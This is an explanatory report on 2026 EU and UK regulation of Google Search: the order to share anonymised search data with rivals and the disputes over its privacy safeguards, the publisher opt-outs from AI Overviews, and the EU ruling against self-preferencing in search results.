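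The order covers records from AI Overviews and the first query of each AI Mode session. The Commission also decided that the Gemini assistant is an entry point to Google Search, but left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks. It has argued that search data gives Gemini an advantage over other assistants, but has not yet obtained the records of how people use Gemini.

Google must send the data in daily batches. The April draft called for sharing with almost no delay, but Google objected, and the final order lets it hold each search back for seven days, or longer if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. A week's delay matters mainly for searches on recent topics. Each recipient can receive the data for up to five years, whereas the US order guarantees only two releases over six years.

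### How Google must anonymise the records

The Commission hired Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer who once led Google's anonymisation consulting team, to help design the method. It is meant to hide who made a search, but not the people they searched for. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, the name can stay in the record as long as nobody can tell who typed it. Desfontaines describes the main steps in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, and the Commission's full decision gives more detail.

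1. **Remove identifiers.** Google deletes account names, internet addresses, device numbers and the time of day, and keeps the date. It puts the records in random order, so that one person's searches no longer sit together.
2. **List the common parts of queries.** Every month, software splits the previous 13 months of queries from signed-in EEA users into parts. A full name, a postal address or a phone number counts as one part, and any other word is a part of its own. If more than 50 users have searched for a part, it goes on an approved list for five years.
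3. **Check every part.** If any part of a query is missing from the list, Google deletes the whole record.
4. **Delete long queries.** The cut-off is the length that 95% of unique queries in the same language fall below. For English, it is between 50 and 75 characters.
5. **Hide each user in a crowd.** Google replaces the user's location with a region, typically of 150,000 to 800,000 people. At least 1,000 signed-in users must have searched that day with the same language, region and type of device. If there are fewer, Google gives only the country, and if there are still too few, it deletes the record.
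6. **Blur the timings.** Google sorts durations, such as the time before a user returned from a page, into five bands.
7. **Rejoin short chains.** Google links up to three queries from one user if the user clicked a suggestion, such as a corrected spelling, or added words to the previous query.

The biggest change from Google's method is in the unit that has to be common. Let U(x) be the number of signed-in users who searched for x in the past 13 months. The tests on the text of a query q are then:

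- Google's first method: keep q if U(q) ≥ 30
- The Commission's method: keep q if U(p) > 50 for every part p of q, and q is shorter than the limit for its language

The new threshold is higher but easier to meet because it applies to parts of a query, and a query that only one person has ever typed can consist entirely of common words. This test removes 10% to 20% of unique queries, compared with 90% to 100% under Google's rule. The length limit removes up to 5% more.

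These steps still remove information that would be useful to rivals. Schäfer and Sapi found that following individual users speeds up learning, but step 1 prevents this except in the short chains of step 7. The length limit could matter more over time, because Google calculates it from queries made in 2025 and people ask AI Mode much longer questions. A 68-character query such as "What time does the Sunday ferry from Mallaig to Eigg leave in winter" might already be too long.

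### Two queries under both methods

Suppose someone in Dublin uses a phone to search for "ferry mallaig to eigg sunday". The table compares this query with one the Commission used to explain how the software splits text.

| | "ferry mallaig to eigg sunday" | "john doe 200 wetstraat brussel 04 12 34 56 78 communications department" |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first method: 30 users typed the same text | Almost certainly fails | Almost certainly fails |
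| New method: parts | Five single words | A full name, an address, a phone number and two single words |
| More than 50 users searched for each part | Probably passes | Probably fails because of the phone number |
| Length | 28 characters, so it passes | 71 characters, so it may fail |
| At least 1,000 similar users that day | Passes easily in Dublin | Not reached |
| Likely result | Rivals receive the record | Google deletes the record |

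Whether Google shares the ferry query depends on the words "mallaig" and "eigg". More than 50 signed-in users across the EEA must have searched for each word, but their searches can be about anything related to the place, such as its weather or walks. If the query passes, a rival learns that someone in Dublin searched for those words on a certain date, which results Google showed, and which ones the person opened. A small search engine might otherwise wait years to receive such a query.

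Misspelled queries often fail the anonymisation test. If a user types "malaig" and Google corrects it, Google tests the two versions separately. If only the corrected query passes, the rival search engine receives the record without the misspelling, and so lacks the pairing of wrong and right spellings that helps build a spell checker.

The address in the second query probably passes because it is the Commission's headquarters, and a name as common as John Doe might pass too. An ordinary person's phone number would not, but a busy press office's number could, because more than 50 people might have searched for it. The record could then go to rivals with John Doe's name in it. The Commission accepts this because the searcher was probably not John Doe. Recipients must still handle John Doe's details under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law.

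### Contracts and audits

The technical steps leave some risk, and the Commission relies on contracts to reduce it. The contracts require recipients to keep the records in a separate, encrypted computing environment, log every access, and delete the records after 13 months. They forbid recipients to copy the records, pass them on, combine them with other data or try, even unsuccessfully, to work out who made a search. Anyone who trains a ranking or retrieval model on the records must also check that the model does not reproduce them in a way that could expose users.

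An independent auditor has to approve these arrangements before a company receives any data, then check them again within six months and every year after that. The auditor also has to confirm that the company has a credible plan to develop its own search technology, so an assistant that only bought results from Bing and had no plans to build anything would probably not qualify. Companies can reuse existing security certificates, and the audit covers only the parts of the business that handle or plan to use the data.

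Google argued that contracts cannot make up for weak anonymisation, partly because neither it nor the Commission could reliably detect a company that broke the rules. Audits are good at checking whether a company has the right access controls and logs. They are less likely to catch an employee who reads the records and recognises a neighbour, because no data has to leave the secure environment. Most of the protection against that threat has to come from the anonymisation itself.

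### What the data will cost

Google's original price rose with the buyer's revenue, from €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries. A full quarterly file cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. A search company with annual revenue of just under €50 million would have paid the lowest price, which comes to €6.4 million a year or about 13% of its revenue, for data that left out nearly all rare queries.

Google said the price should reflect what the data is worth, as it does when companies license patents. Nobody sells anything similar, so Google estimated the value in several ways. The highest estimate was $20 billion to $25 billion in total. Potential buyers replied that the data is a by-product of running a search engine and that a price based on its value would reward Google for being the only company that has it.

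The Commission based the price on cost. Google may recover the extra cost of preparing, anonymising, storing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than its average cost of capital. It may not charge for building its search engine. Very large companies, such as Microsoft, may have to pay an additional margin, but small and medium-sized ones never have to. The US order also ties the price to marginal cost but allows no return on capital.

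A cost-based price can still be high, because recipients share the one-off costs of setting up the system. The European Commission says that each company's share depends on how many have started an audit or qualified within six months of the decision. If the shared cost were, say, €12 million, twelve companies would pay €1 million each, but two would pay €6 million each. Later entrants pay the same share as the first, so low early participation could keep the price high for small companies that apply years later.

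### Google's claim to have identified users

On 27 April 2026, Google told Politico that its security team had taken less than two hours to reverse-engineer the Commission's draft anonymisation method and link queries to named users. Some matches revealed sensitive details such as a pregnancy. Google scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii also made the two-hour claim in a letter to the Commission, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*.

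The Commission disputes what this proves, saying Google tested the draft for at least two months with 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power. The team also worked without the access controls and logs that recipients must have. These are reasonable objections to the two-hour figure but not to the matches themselves, because an insider who has already passed the access controls could use some of the same techniques.

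The Commission also says the matches were compatible with its definition of residual risk, the small risk that may be left for contracts to address. Under that definition, the technical steps fail if any of the following is possible:

- Someone can choose a particular person and, with significant probability, find some of that person's searches with high certainty.
- Someone can choose a record at random and, with significant probability, identify who made the search with high certainty.
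- Someone can identify large numbers of users with high certainty by fairly simple methods.

Google had looked for the worst cases in the data, and the Commission's definition allows a few of these. The definition gives no numbers for "significant", "high" or "large", so it is hard for an outsider to tell when the method has failed. Even a very low rate of identification can affect many people. If Google released a billion records a day and an attacker could identify one in a million, that would be 1,000 searches every day.

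The Commission's two outside experts, including Desfontaines, tested whether an attacker could link searches by the same person. Such linking was the problem with the search logs that the internet company AOL published in 2006, with numbers in place of users' names. Readers could combine one user's searches about numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper and a surname. In one test, a language model suggested which records belonged together, and the experts examined the five most sensitive of its 30,000 suggested groups. Many of the groups were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anybody.

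The second test measured how often an attacker would link queries correctly. In a group of 1,000, the success rate was as low as 10% for moderately similar queries and close to chance for unrelated ones. Very similar queries were much easier to link, and Google noticed that the experts had reported a success rate of 20% for these in groups of 5,000, when the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error that left the findings unchanged, because the real danger lies in linking unrelated searches into a profile. The tests do support the narrower point that unrelated searches are hard to link. Google also criticised the tests for concentrating on English queries and on searches made on the same day, whereas a recipient would hold 13 months of records.

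In response to some of Google's findings, the Commission replaced small map squares with much larger regions and raised the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000. It says 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. The two-hour claim applies to the weaker draft, so it is poor evidence about the final method, but it suggests the draft needed fixing.

### Problems the final method leaves

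The independent privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik also criticised the April draft in *The European Commission is turning Google Search into a privacy and national-security risk*, objecting that its method treats a query as safe because its parts are common. "John Smith cancer diagnosis" would pass even if only one person had ever typed it. The final method still allows this. *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary, argues, by contrast, that a query nobody else has typed need not identify the person who typed it. That is true of the ferry query and probably of most others. The argument is less reassuring for queries that contain a name, because people search for themselves and their families.

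Olejnik also described how an attacker with enough Google accounts could manipulate the approved list. The attacker could search for a private person's name from each account and put the name on the list for five years. Later queries containing it would be more likely to pass. The final order keeps the threshold of 50 users. Google must remove fake traffic from the data it shares, and its filters might catch such a campaign, but a patient attacker could spread the searches over months.

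His most serious attack uses websites' visitor logs. Suppose a woman searches for a cancer treatment and opens a page on a clinic's website. The clinic's server records the visit, her internet address and her device, but not her query. Anyone who held both the clinic's logs and the anonymised search records could match them by page, date, region and device. If hers was the only visit to that page from her region that day, they would learn her exact query.

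Larger regions and the removal of exact times make such matches less certain but do not prevent them for rarely visited pages, and the group of 1,000 similar users offers no protection if only one of them opened the page. In May, Google proposed sharing an address only if at least two users with the same language, region and device had seen it. The Commission calculated that this would remove between 50% and 60% of result addresses, many of them presumably the obscure pages that rivals most need to find. It chose to keep the addresses and ban recipients from linking the records with other data, so the protection against this attack is mostly contractual.

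Olejnik's warning that a hostile state could set up a fake search engine is less convincing now. Such a search engine would need 50,000 users, an independent audit, and either two years of operation or €50 million. The Commission also dropped the draft's requirement for an automated connection to Google's systems, so recipients download the records instead.

Google's May proposal would have replaced each rare query with the closest common one. "Bus from dundrum to red cow" would have become "dundrum to red cow", which no longer shows that the person wanted a bus. Over 13 months, fewer than 10% of unique queries would have kept their original wording. Google then asked for 60 days to develop a better method and 30 to test it. The Commission refused because the law gave it six months to finish. Google had known since December 2023 that the Commission was dissatisfied, though more time might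 have produced a better method.

### What counts as anonymous

The technical dispute rests on a legal one about whether contracts can count towards anonymisation. Google says they cannot, because anonymisation must make identification practically impossible before the data leaves its servers. The Commission relies on draft guidelines that it wrote with the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Under these guidelines, contracts and security rules can supplement changes to the data, and gatekeepers should choose the method that keeps the data most useful.

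The board's involvement gives the Commission's position some weight. The two bodies discussed the method four times between February and June 2026, and the board sent written comments in May. But the guidelines were still a draft, and the Commission alone made the decision. Google complained that it had not received the minutes of those meetings. On 8 July, eight days before the decision, the board also opened a consultation on new general guidelines for anonymisation, to replace its 2014 test. CIPL's *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), from a privacy think tank that supports the data sharing, points out that regulators are settling the same question in several places without always coordinating. A court could therefore judge the order against a standard that the board has since changed.

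Both sides paid some of the people who supplied evidence. During the public consultation, Google contacted more than 60 organisations and academics, and it has confirmed that it paid several respondents to take part. One of its leaflets claimed that the data would be released "in the wild", although only audited companies can receive it. The Commission says that it considered every response on its merits. Desfontaines, a paid adviser to the Commission, helped to test a method he had helped to design. Independent researchers cannot repeat either side's tests without the data, so the best check would be one that neither side pays for. The Commission can reopen the order if independent testing produces new facts, and it must review how the order is working within two years.

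### The appeal and the November deadline

According to *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026), Google appealed against the order at the EU's General Court on 29 September 2026. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director of competition, said that the order would force the company to share private searches "without sufficient anonymization". Nick Fox, a senior vice president, added that the data could leak once it left Google's data centres. He also made a separate point about who would benefit, saying that most of the companies receiving the data would not be European.

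An appeal does not automatically suspend an EU decision, so Google also asked the court to pause the order, as The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports. To get a pause, Google has to show that it has an arguable case and that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. The second requirement explains the warning in the title of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Google's argument is strongest on irreparable harm, because a court cannot undo a leak of search records. The Commission can reply that the contracts and audits make a leak unlikely, and that each month of delay lets Google extend its lead. By early December there was no public report of a ruling on either the appeal or the request for a pause.

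| Deadline | What Google must do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2026 | Submit an application form and publish a page explaining how to apply | Google was taking applications through an online form |
| September 2026 | Provide template licences and cost estimates | No public confirmation |
| November 2026 | Finish the anonymised dataset and explain any delay beyond seven days | No public confirmation |
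| January 2027 | Set the final price | Not yet due |

On its page for applicants, Google promised data samples from 16 November, four months after the decision. Buyers can choose 1,000 real rows free of charge, up to 10 million artificial queries or, if they have passed the first audit, 5% of the real dataset. Google also says on the page that the order requires it "to provide personal data to recipients". The Commission agrees that the records contain personal data, but only about the people whom users search for.

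If the court does not intervene, the first companies could receive data in early 2027. Google could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue if it refused to comply. The Knight-Georgetown Institute called the Commission's April draft a useful model for other jurisdictions. The US plaintiffs must still choose their privacy safeguards and could use the final method, but they would have to adapt it because its approved list and length limits come from European searches.

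## Whether websites can refuse AI use without leaving search

The American and European orders can give competitors some of Google's search records, but competitors still have to fetch web pages themselves, and each site's owner decides which crawlers to admit. Few owners can refuse Google, because most need the visitors its search sends them. Until 2026, these sites had no good way to keep their text out of Google's AI answers while staying in its search results, although they could refuse OpenAI without losing their place there.

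### One crawler for two purposes

A site gives crawlers instructions in a text file called robots.txt, which names each crawler and lists what it may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but Google and OpenAI say their main crawlers follow the file.

Suppose the Eigg ferry operator wants people to read the timetable on its own site, where they can also buy tickets. It can block GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, without affecting its Google results. If it blocks Googlebot, Google can no longer read the timetable, so the page drops out of the results or appears only as a bare link. If it allows Googlebot, the timetable enters the search index, which also supplies AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google tells site owners that these features are "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems". An AI Overview can then give the sailing time at the top of the results page, and the reader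 may never visit the operator's site.

Older settings let websites separate AI use from search only crudely. The nosnippet tag keeps a page out of AI Overviews, but Search Engine Journal notes that it also removes the text preview under the page's ordinary link. In February 2026 a senior Google executive called a finer control a "huge engineering project", according to PPC Land (2026). Google began testing one less than four months later.

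### What Google-Extended covers

A site can list Google-Extended in robots.txt to limit what Google may do with its pages. Google-Extended has no crawler of its own, and Googlebot still fetches the pages. The setting keeps content out of the training of future Gemini models and out of grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex. It did not control whether content appeared in AI Overviews or AI Mode.

At the US remedies hearing in May 2025, Google's Eli Collins agreed that the company's search division could still train on content that publishers had withheld through the setting, Bloomberg reported. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the final decision behind the British rules, is consistent with his testimony. Google told the regulator that it could stop adding withheld content back when it fine-tuned existing models for AI search, but could not remove content that the models had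 already learned from.

The settings now divide the work as follows.

| Setting | What it refuses | Effect on ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|
| Noindex tag | All use in Google Search | The page disappears |
| Nosnippet tag | AI Overviews and text previews | The link stays without a preview |
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models and of the models behind AI search, and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex | None |
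| Search generative AI control, introduced in June 2026 | Links and grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles | None, according to Google |

### How many sites refuse only Google's rivals

There is little evidence on how many sites admit Googlebot but refuse other AI crawlers. Elizabeth Reid testified that few do but gave no count, and the Reuters Institute survey that Jing cites covers only major news publishers.

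According to figures the CMA cites, Googlebot made about half of all visits by web crawlers in May 2025, while Google's image crawler made 3.3% and the company's other crawlers made 4.3%. These figures don't show whether Googlebot makes so many visits because sites admit it or because Google spends more on crawling than anyone else.

Anyone can read a site's robots.txt file, so researchers could compare each site's rules for Googlebot and GPTBot across a fixed list of sites. They would also have to weight the sites by how much they publish. If 20 sites out of 1,000 refused GPTBot, the share would be 2%, but those 20 might publish a third of the news on the list. This method would still miss sites that block crawlers at the server without mentioning them in the file.

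### What AI Overviews do to clicks

Publishers object mainly because they lose visitors when Google answers a question on its own page. The best-known study, by the US-based Pew Research Center, used the browsing records of 900 American adults, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). 陳's *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (2026) reports that participants clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when an AI Overview appeared and 15% of the time when none did. They clicked a source cited in the Overview only 1% of the time.

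Google called the Pew study's method flawed and its set of queries unrepresentative. The objection is reasonable because Pew compared different searches. Suppose 100 people ask how many feet are in a mile and 10 of them click a result, while another 100 look for a hotel in Mallaig and 30 click. If Google adds an AI Overview only to the first question, the click rate will be 10% with an Overview and 30% without one, even if nobody has changed their behaviour.

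Data from the marketing agency Seer Interactive (2026) suggests that this kind of sorting may be happening. For queries without an AI Overview, the click rate on ordinary results rose from 2.8% in January 2025 to 3.8% in February 2026. Google may have been adding Overviews to the questions that drew few clicks. The same caution applies to an Ahrefs study of 300,000 search phrases, which used combined data from Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners. It found that AI Overviews were associated with a 58% lower click rate for the top result. This is a correlation, and Ahrefs sells search data to people who worry about search traffic.

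Sorting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since an answer at the top of the page gives many people what they were looking for. Google says that people who use its AI features are more satisfied and search more often. More searches could make up for fewer clicks per search, but if AI Overviews caused the whole difference that Pew found, searches that show one would have to grow by about two-thirds to bring websites as many clicks as before. Judge Mehta recorded a far smaller rise across all of Google's US queries, though growth has since accelerated.

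In click data published on 1 December 2026, Google reported that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate (the share of appearances that lead to a click) there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked several publishers' sites and found that most did not have a higher rate in the AI features, but warned that the sites were not a fair sample. AI appearances rose on every site between the two periods compared, but click-through rates fell on most.

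Neither result measures lost traffic, because the reports don't show how many visits a site would have had without AI Overviews. Google could measure any loss by hiding them from a random group of users. Outside researchers could run a smaller version of this experiment with a browser extension, like the one Allcott and colleagues used to study search defaults.

### What a site can refuse under the British rules

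On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed its first conduct requirement on Google. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let any publisher stop pages collected for search from being used to train or ground its generative AI. The duty covers AI Overviews, AI Mode, the Gemini assistant and Vertex, even though the UK designation still excludes the assistant. Publishers anywhere can use the controls, but the duty applies only to AI output shown to people in the UK.

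The CMA first proposed leaving fine-tuning within search out of publishers' right to opt out. Publishers objected that Google could then train its models on articles it was no longer allowed to retrieve, and the final version counts fine-tuning as training. Google had warned that excluding content from fine-tuning might harm publishers, because it uses the same models to judge relevance when it ranks pages. The CMA thought Google could limit that risk.

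The CMA did not give publishers every separate control they wanted. A site can refuse AI Overviews and still allow training, or do the reverse. But Google-Extended controls both training and grounding in the Gemini app, so a site cannot refuse training and still supply sources to the app. Google argued that publishers could otherwise get traffic from grounded answers while withholding the training material that makes those answers possible. The CMA did not require Google to separate the two because it saw no evidence that this was necessary. It also rejected separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode because it thought they would make the controls too complicated.

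Google must let sites withhold individual directories and pages from AI search. Google's help page for the new setting, *Search generative AI control*, describes how this works for directories. A newspaper can exclude its whole site except the recipes section, or exclude only the recipes. Excluded content usually disappears from the AI features within a few days.

Google resisted giving websites control over individual pages, saying this would require constant recrawling and confuse users. The CMA found no evidence that page-level control would require more crawling, and Google later accepted that it could build the control in nine months.

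Some uses remain even after a site opts out:

- Google may keep using the site's content to improve Search generally, for example to understand the language people use.
- Models keep what they learned before the site opted out.
- Google may not pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use open datasets that obtained the same pages legally. A site that wants to close this route also has to refuse crawlers such as Common Crawl's.
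- Other sites can repeat the information, and Google's help page warns that their content may look similar. If the tourist board copies the ferry timetable, the operator's refusal will not keep the sailing times out of an AI Overview.

### Credit, click data and protection from demotion

Google must take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately in AI search and give readers a clear way to reach the source. Many publishers wanted the rule to require "prominent" credit or set a minimum standard. The CMA's draft referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, but the regulator dropped the phrase because nobody could reliably identify those sources. Google had argued that the draft might require it to list dozens of irrelevant pages. The final wording also lets Google consider users' experience and the look of the page, so a small link at the end of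 a long answer might still comply.

Google must also explain how it chooses which sources to credit and how it checks its answers for accuracy, but it doesn't have to publish accuracy scores. The CMA reasoned that publishing scores from Google alone would put it at a disadvantage, since readers could not compare them with its rivals' scores. The CMA had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than those of similar services.

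Publishers need to know what they would lose by opting out. In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA therefore expects Google to report how often each publisher's content appeared in AI search, how many people clicked and the resulting click-through rate. Publishers should also be able to identify visitors from AI answers in their own records and check whether they stay longer or buy more. Because Google argued that people move between AI Overviews and AI Mode in one session, it may combine the figures for the two, so a publisher cannot tell which feature sends it readers.

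Google may not demote a site in ordinary results or remove its text previews because it opted out. The rule prohibits deliberate penalties, but the CMA accepts that Google may be unable to prevent every side effect on ranking. For example, a page that appears in fewer places might gradually collect fewer of the clicks that count in its favour.

The line between AI features and "ordinary results" may also be hard to draw. NewzDash, which sells tracking tools to publishers, found that Google placed its Top Stories panel inside AI Overviews for some trending news in the US. Search Engine Journal concluded that opting out of AI could mean opting out of Top Stories too. The British ban on demotion applies outside the AI features, so it might not cover a news panel that Google moved inside one.

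### The timetable

The CMA's binding notice gives Google six months to implement all the changes except control over single pages, for which it has nine. The CMA's press release gave nine months for all the changes, and reports have used both figures.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | The CMA imposes the requirement, and Google starts testing its new control with some UK site owners |
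| 17 June 2026 | Google starts acting on the choices of sites in the test |
| 3 December 2026 | Every duty applies except control over single pages |
| 3 January 2027 | Google's first compliance report is due |
| 3 March 2027 | Control over single pages becomes compulsory |
| 10 October 2030 | The requirement ends, unless the CMA extends it |

Google made several changes just before the December deadline. In June its reports showed how often pages appeared in AI features but not how often people clicked. Google added clicks and click-through rates on 1 December, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*. The next day it combined its advice on controls, attribution and recognising search visitors, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*.

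In July, Google's help page still said that only some site owners had the new control. As of 5 December, there was no public confirmation that every site could use it. The first compliance report must include data on how many publishers use each control.

### Why the CMA did not split the crawler

Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI. A site could then refuse the AI crawler in robots.txt, as it can already refuse GPTBot, and check its server logs to see whether the crawler still visited. Under the current rules, publishers have to trust Google to apply their choices after Googlebot has collected the pages.

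The CMA judged the two approaches about equally effective and chose the cheaper one. With separate crawlers, Google would have to crawl much of the web twice, and small extra costs for each site would add up across billions of sites. The regulator also pointed out that a second crawler could not stop Google from passing pages crawled for search to its AI teams, so someone would still have to inspect its systems. That is a good answer to the claim that separation would make inspection unnecessary, but separate crawlers would still give publishers some evidence of their own.

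The cost comparison relied partly on Google's estimates, which several respondents doubted because Google already runs more than one crawler. The CMA replied that the others are much smaller than Googlebot. Microsoft, which competes with Google, also called separating the crawlers disproportionate.

### The American lawsuits and the European inquiry

Judge Mehta refused to order similar controls in the US because Google's treatment of websites was not part of the violation he had found. The British rules did not require a finding of a violation, and the CMA says that Google's designation does not imply any anti-competitive behaviour.

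American publishers therefore have to prove their own cases. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in federal court in Washington on 12 September 2025. It alleges that Google forces publishers to supply content to its AI systems while cutting the traffic they receive in return. In a separate case brought by the *Helena World Chronicle*, a judge ruled on 20 March 2026 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they were not entitled to bring those claims. The judge did not decide whether using publishers' content for AI can break competition law. PPC Land described both cases in June 2026 but mentioned no ruling on Penske's claims.

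On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google used publishers' content for AI without paying them fairly or giving them a workable way to refuse. The investigation is separate from the Digital Markets Act order on search data. The Commission has to prove an infringement before it can impose a fine, which could reach 10% of Google's worldwide revenue.

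The Commission has since asked publishers about the control that Google introduced in June. Their replies, due on 28 August, may influence whether the Commission accepts the control as sufficient, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. In October, five French publishers' groups added evidence to the investigation, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*.

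The French evidence concerns the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026. Researchers could compare French sites before and after that date with sites in countries that already had AI Overviews, which could be a better test than Pew's. The publishers have an interest in the result, so the Commission would need Google's traffic records to check it.

In August, a French publishers' trade association also asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for using articles in AI Overviews, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not announced a decision by early December.

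### Bargaining power and the quality of AI answers

The British requirement does not make Google pay publishers. The CMA expects the right to refuse to strengthen publishers' bargaining position, but that depends on how easily Google can replace them. Suppose ten newspapers cover the same story, and links in an AI Overview bring each of them 100 visits. A newspaper that opts out alone loses those visits, while Google still has nine sources. If all ten opt out, Google has to pay one of them or answer without news coverage. Each newspaper gains when the others refuse but would rather not be first, and competition law may stop them from agreeing to opt out together.

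A site with unique information, or a large publisher whose absence readers would notice, is in a stronger position. Some respondents told the CMA that AI Overviews were too prominent for most publishers to leave, and that the regulator should move faster on payment terms. The CMA says it will bring forward further measures if they are needed. One respondent argued that Google's greater bargaining power had undermined the EU's copyright directive, which gave publishers a right to refuse or charge a fee.

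If many publishers refuse, AI answers could get worse. The CMA expects little effect because Google's index is very large and Google can pay for content it needs. That is plausible for common facts, which many pages repeat, but less so for original reporting and obscure subjects, where only one or two pages may have a good account.

Sites that opt out of AI use would probably differ from those that don't. A newspaper earns money when people visit its pages, so it has a reason to withhold them. A broadband company wants an assistant to recommend its product and will supply text for free. Opt-outs could therefore tilt AI answers towards companies' own marketing, even if the number of available pages hardly changed. The new controls limit this a little, because a newspaper can withhold its investigations while leaving its travel information available.

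Doing nothing could also reduce the supply of good sources. If AI Overviews take away the visits that pay for reporting, publishers will produce less of it, and every company's assistants will have less to draw on. The CMA judged that protecting publishers' incentives outweighed the modest loss of quality it expected from opt-outs. It called the benefits potentially very large but said it could not quantify them precisely, and Google said the estimates were too high. The compliance data will show how many sites opt out. To find out whether answers get worse, researchers would have to ask the same questions over time and check the accuracy of the answers and the kinds of source behind them.

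## Rules on how search results and AI answers are ranked

A website that stays in Google's results still depends on where Google places it. Google has its own services for many of the things people search for, including flights, hotels, maps and translation, so it often has to rank its own services against competing ones. *Explaining self-preferencing* (Rijo, 2026) uses the term for a platform treating its own products better than the competing products it carries. For example, someone searching for a hotel in Mallaig might see Google's hotel listings, with prices and a map, above a plain link to a booking site.

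The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price comparison service in search results, and the EU's courts upheld the decision, as PYMNTS reports. That case fell under ordinary competition law, so the Commission had to show that Google's conduct could harm competition. The Digital Markets Act now bans self-preferencing by gatekeepers outright.

Ranking matters even more in generated answers, because a results page has room for ten or more links, while a ChatGPT answer typically cites only about three pages. If an assistant's owner gave one of those three places to its own service, everyone else would compete for the other two.

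### The European decision of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google had broken Article 6(5) of the Act, which forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies and requires fair, transparent and non-discriminatory ranking conditions. According to PPC Land, the decision covers nine Google services: the units for products, flights, trains, lodging and places, along with Google Maps, translation, sports information and games.

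The Commission asked three questions about each one:

1. Does Google offer a service that is distinct from web search?
2. Do other companies offer similar services that also appear in Google's results?
3. Does Google give its own service more prominence?

Games are the simplest case. When someone searches for "play solitaire", Google shows a playable game that its own programmers wrote. Other solitaire websites get ordinary links.

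Google and the Commission disagreed most about what counts as a distinct service. The Commission looked at what each unit does and where its content comes from. A unit that lets people filter hotels by date and price before booking does more than find web pages. Google fills its sports panel mainly with data licensed from a chosen group of suppliers, so the panel does not come from a search across the web. Sports sites with similar information, such as Kicker.de, appear as ordinary results.

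Google replied that the law allows search results in any format, including direct answers, and that crawling is only one way to collect information. It also asked for evidence of what users think they are using. The Commission accepted the point about formats, but it judged each unit by its functions and did not require user surveys. It also did not accept that a competing service counts as similar only if users see it as a substitute.

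To compare prominence, the Commission looked at how often each service appeared, how much information it showed, whether it had pictures or a special unit, and what people could do with it on the page. It also objected to Google requiring competitors, without good reason, to become its business partners to get equal prominence, because that turns them into suppliers to Google's own service.

The Act does not require proof of harm, which makes the ban easier to enforce. The Commission therefore did not measure lost traffic or sales, so its decision does not show how much business competitors lost.

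The €460 million fine was about 0.13% of the 2025 turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The legal maximum was 10%, or roughly €35.6 billion. In setting the fine, the Commission took into account that this was one of its first decisions under the Act. The order to change the results page puts more pressure on Google than the fine does. Google had 60 days to comply, after which the Commission could impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. At the maximum rate, these would exceed the fine within ten days.

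### What Google changed in Europe

The Commission left the method to Google, which could give similar services the same prominence as its own or remove its own services' advantage. On 8 September Google launched a new layout across the European Economic Area. Search Engine Journal's *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* reports that searches for hotels, flights, long-distance trains or buses, and products can now show a unit filled by approved booking and comparison sites. Google's algorithm still decides which site comes first. That site's listings are open by default, and users can switch to another. A separate unit for suppliers, such as individual hotels and airlines, appears only when the first unit does.

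Foo, in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*, reports that Google called the changes the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history. Google said tests with millions of Europeans had shown high dissatisfaction because people had to retype their queries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that every figure behind the warning comes from Google.

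Google also says its earlier changes under the Act cut free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. That figure has some outside support. PPC Land (2026) reports that Mirai, a hotel technology company, found 30% fewer clicks and 36% fewer direct bookings for hotels in the countries covered by the Act than in other markets.

The law did not necessarily require the design that caused these losses. In *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the company was having to remove features such as instant hotel prices. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer, had already disputed a similar claim in 2025, arguing that Google chose a design that set hotels and airlines against booking sites and then blamed the law. Höppner is right that the order does not require Google to remove any feature. But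 opening live prices to many competitors may be harder than removing them, so Google's choice may not have been a tactic.

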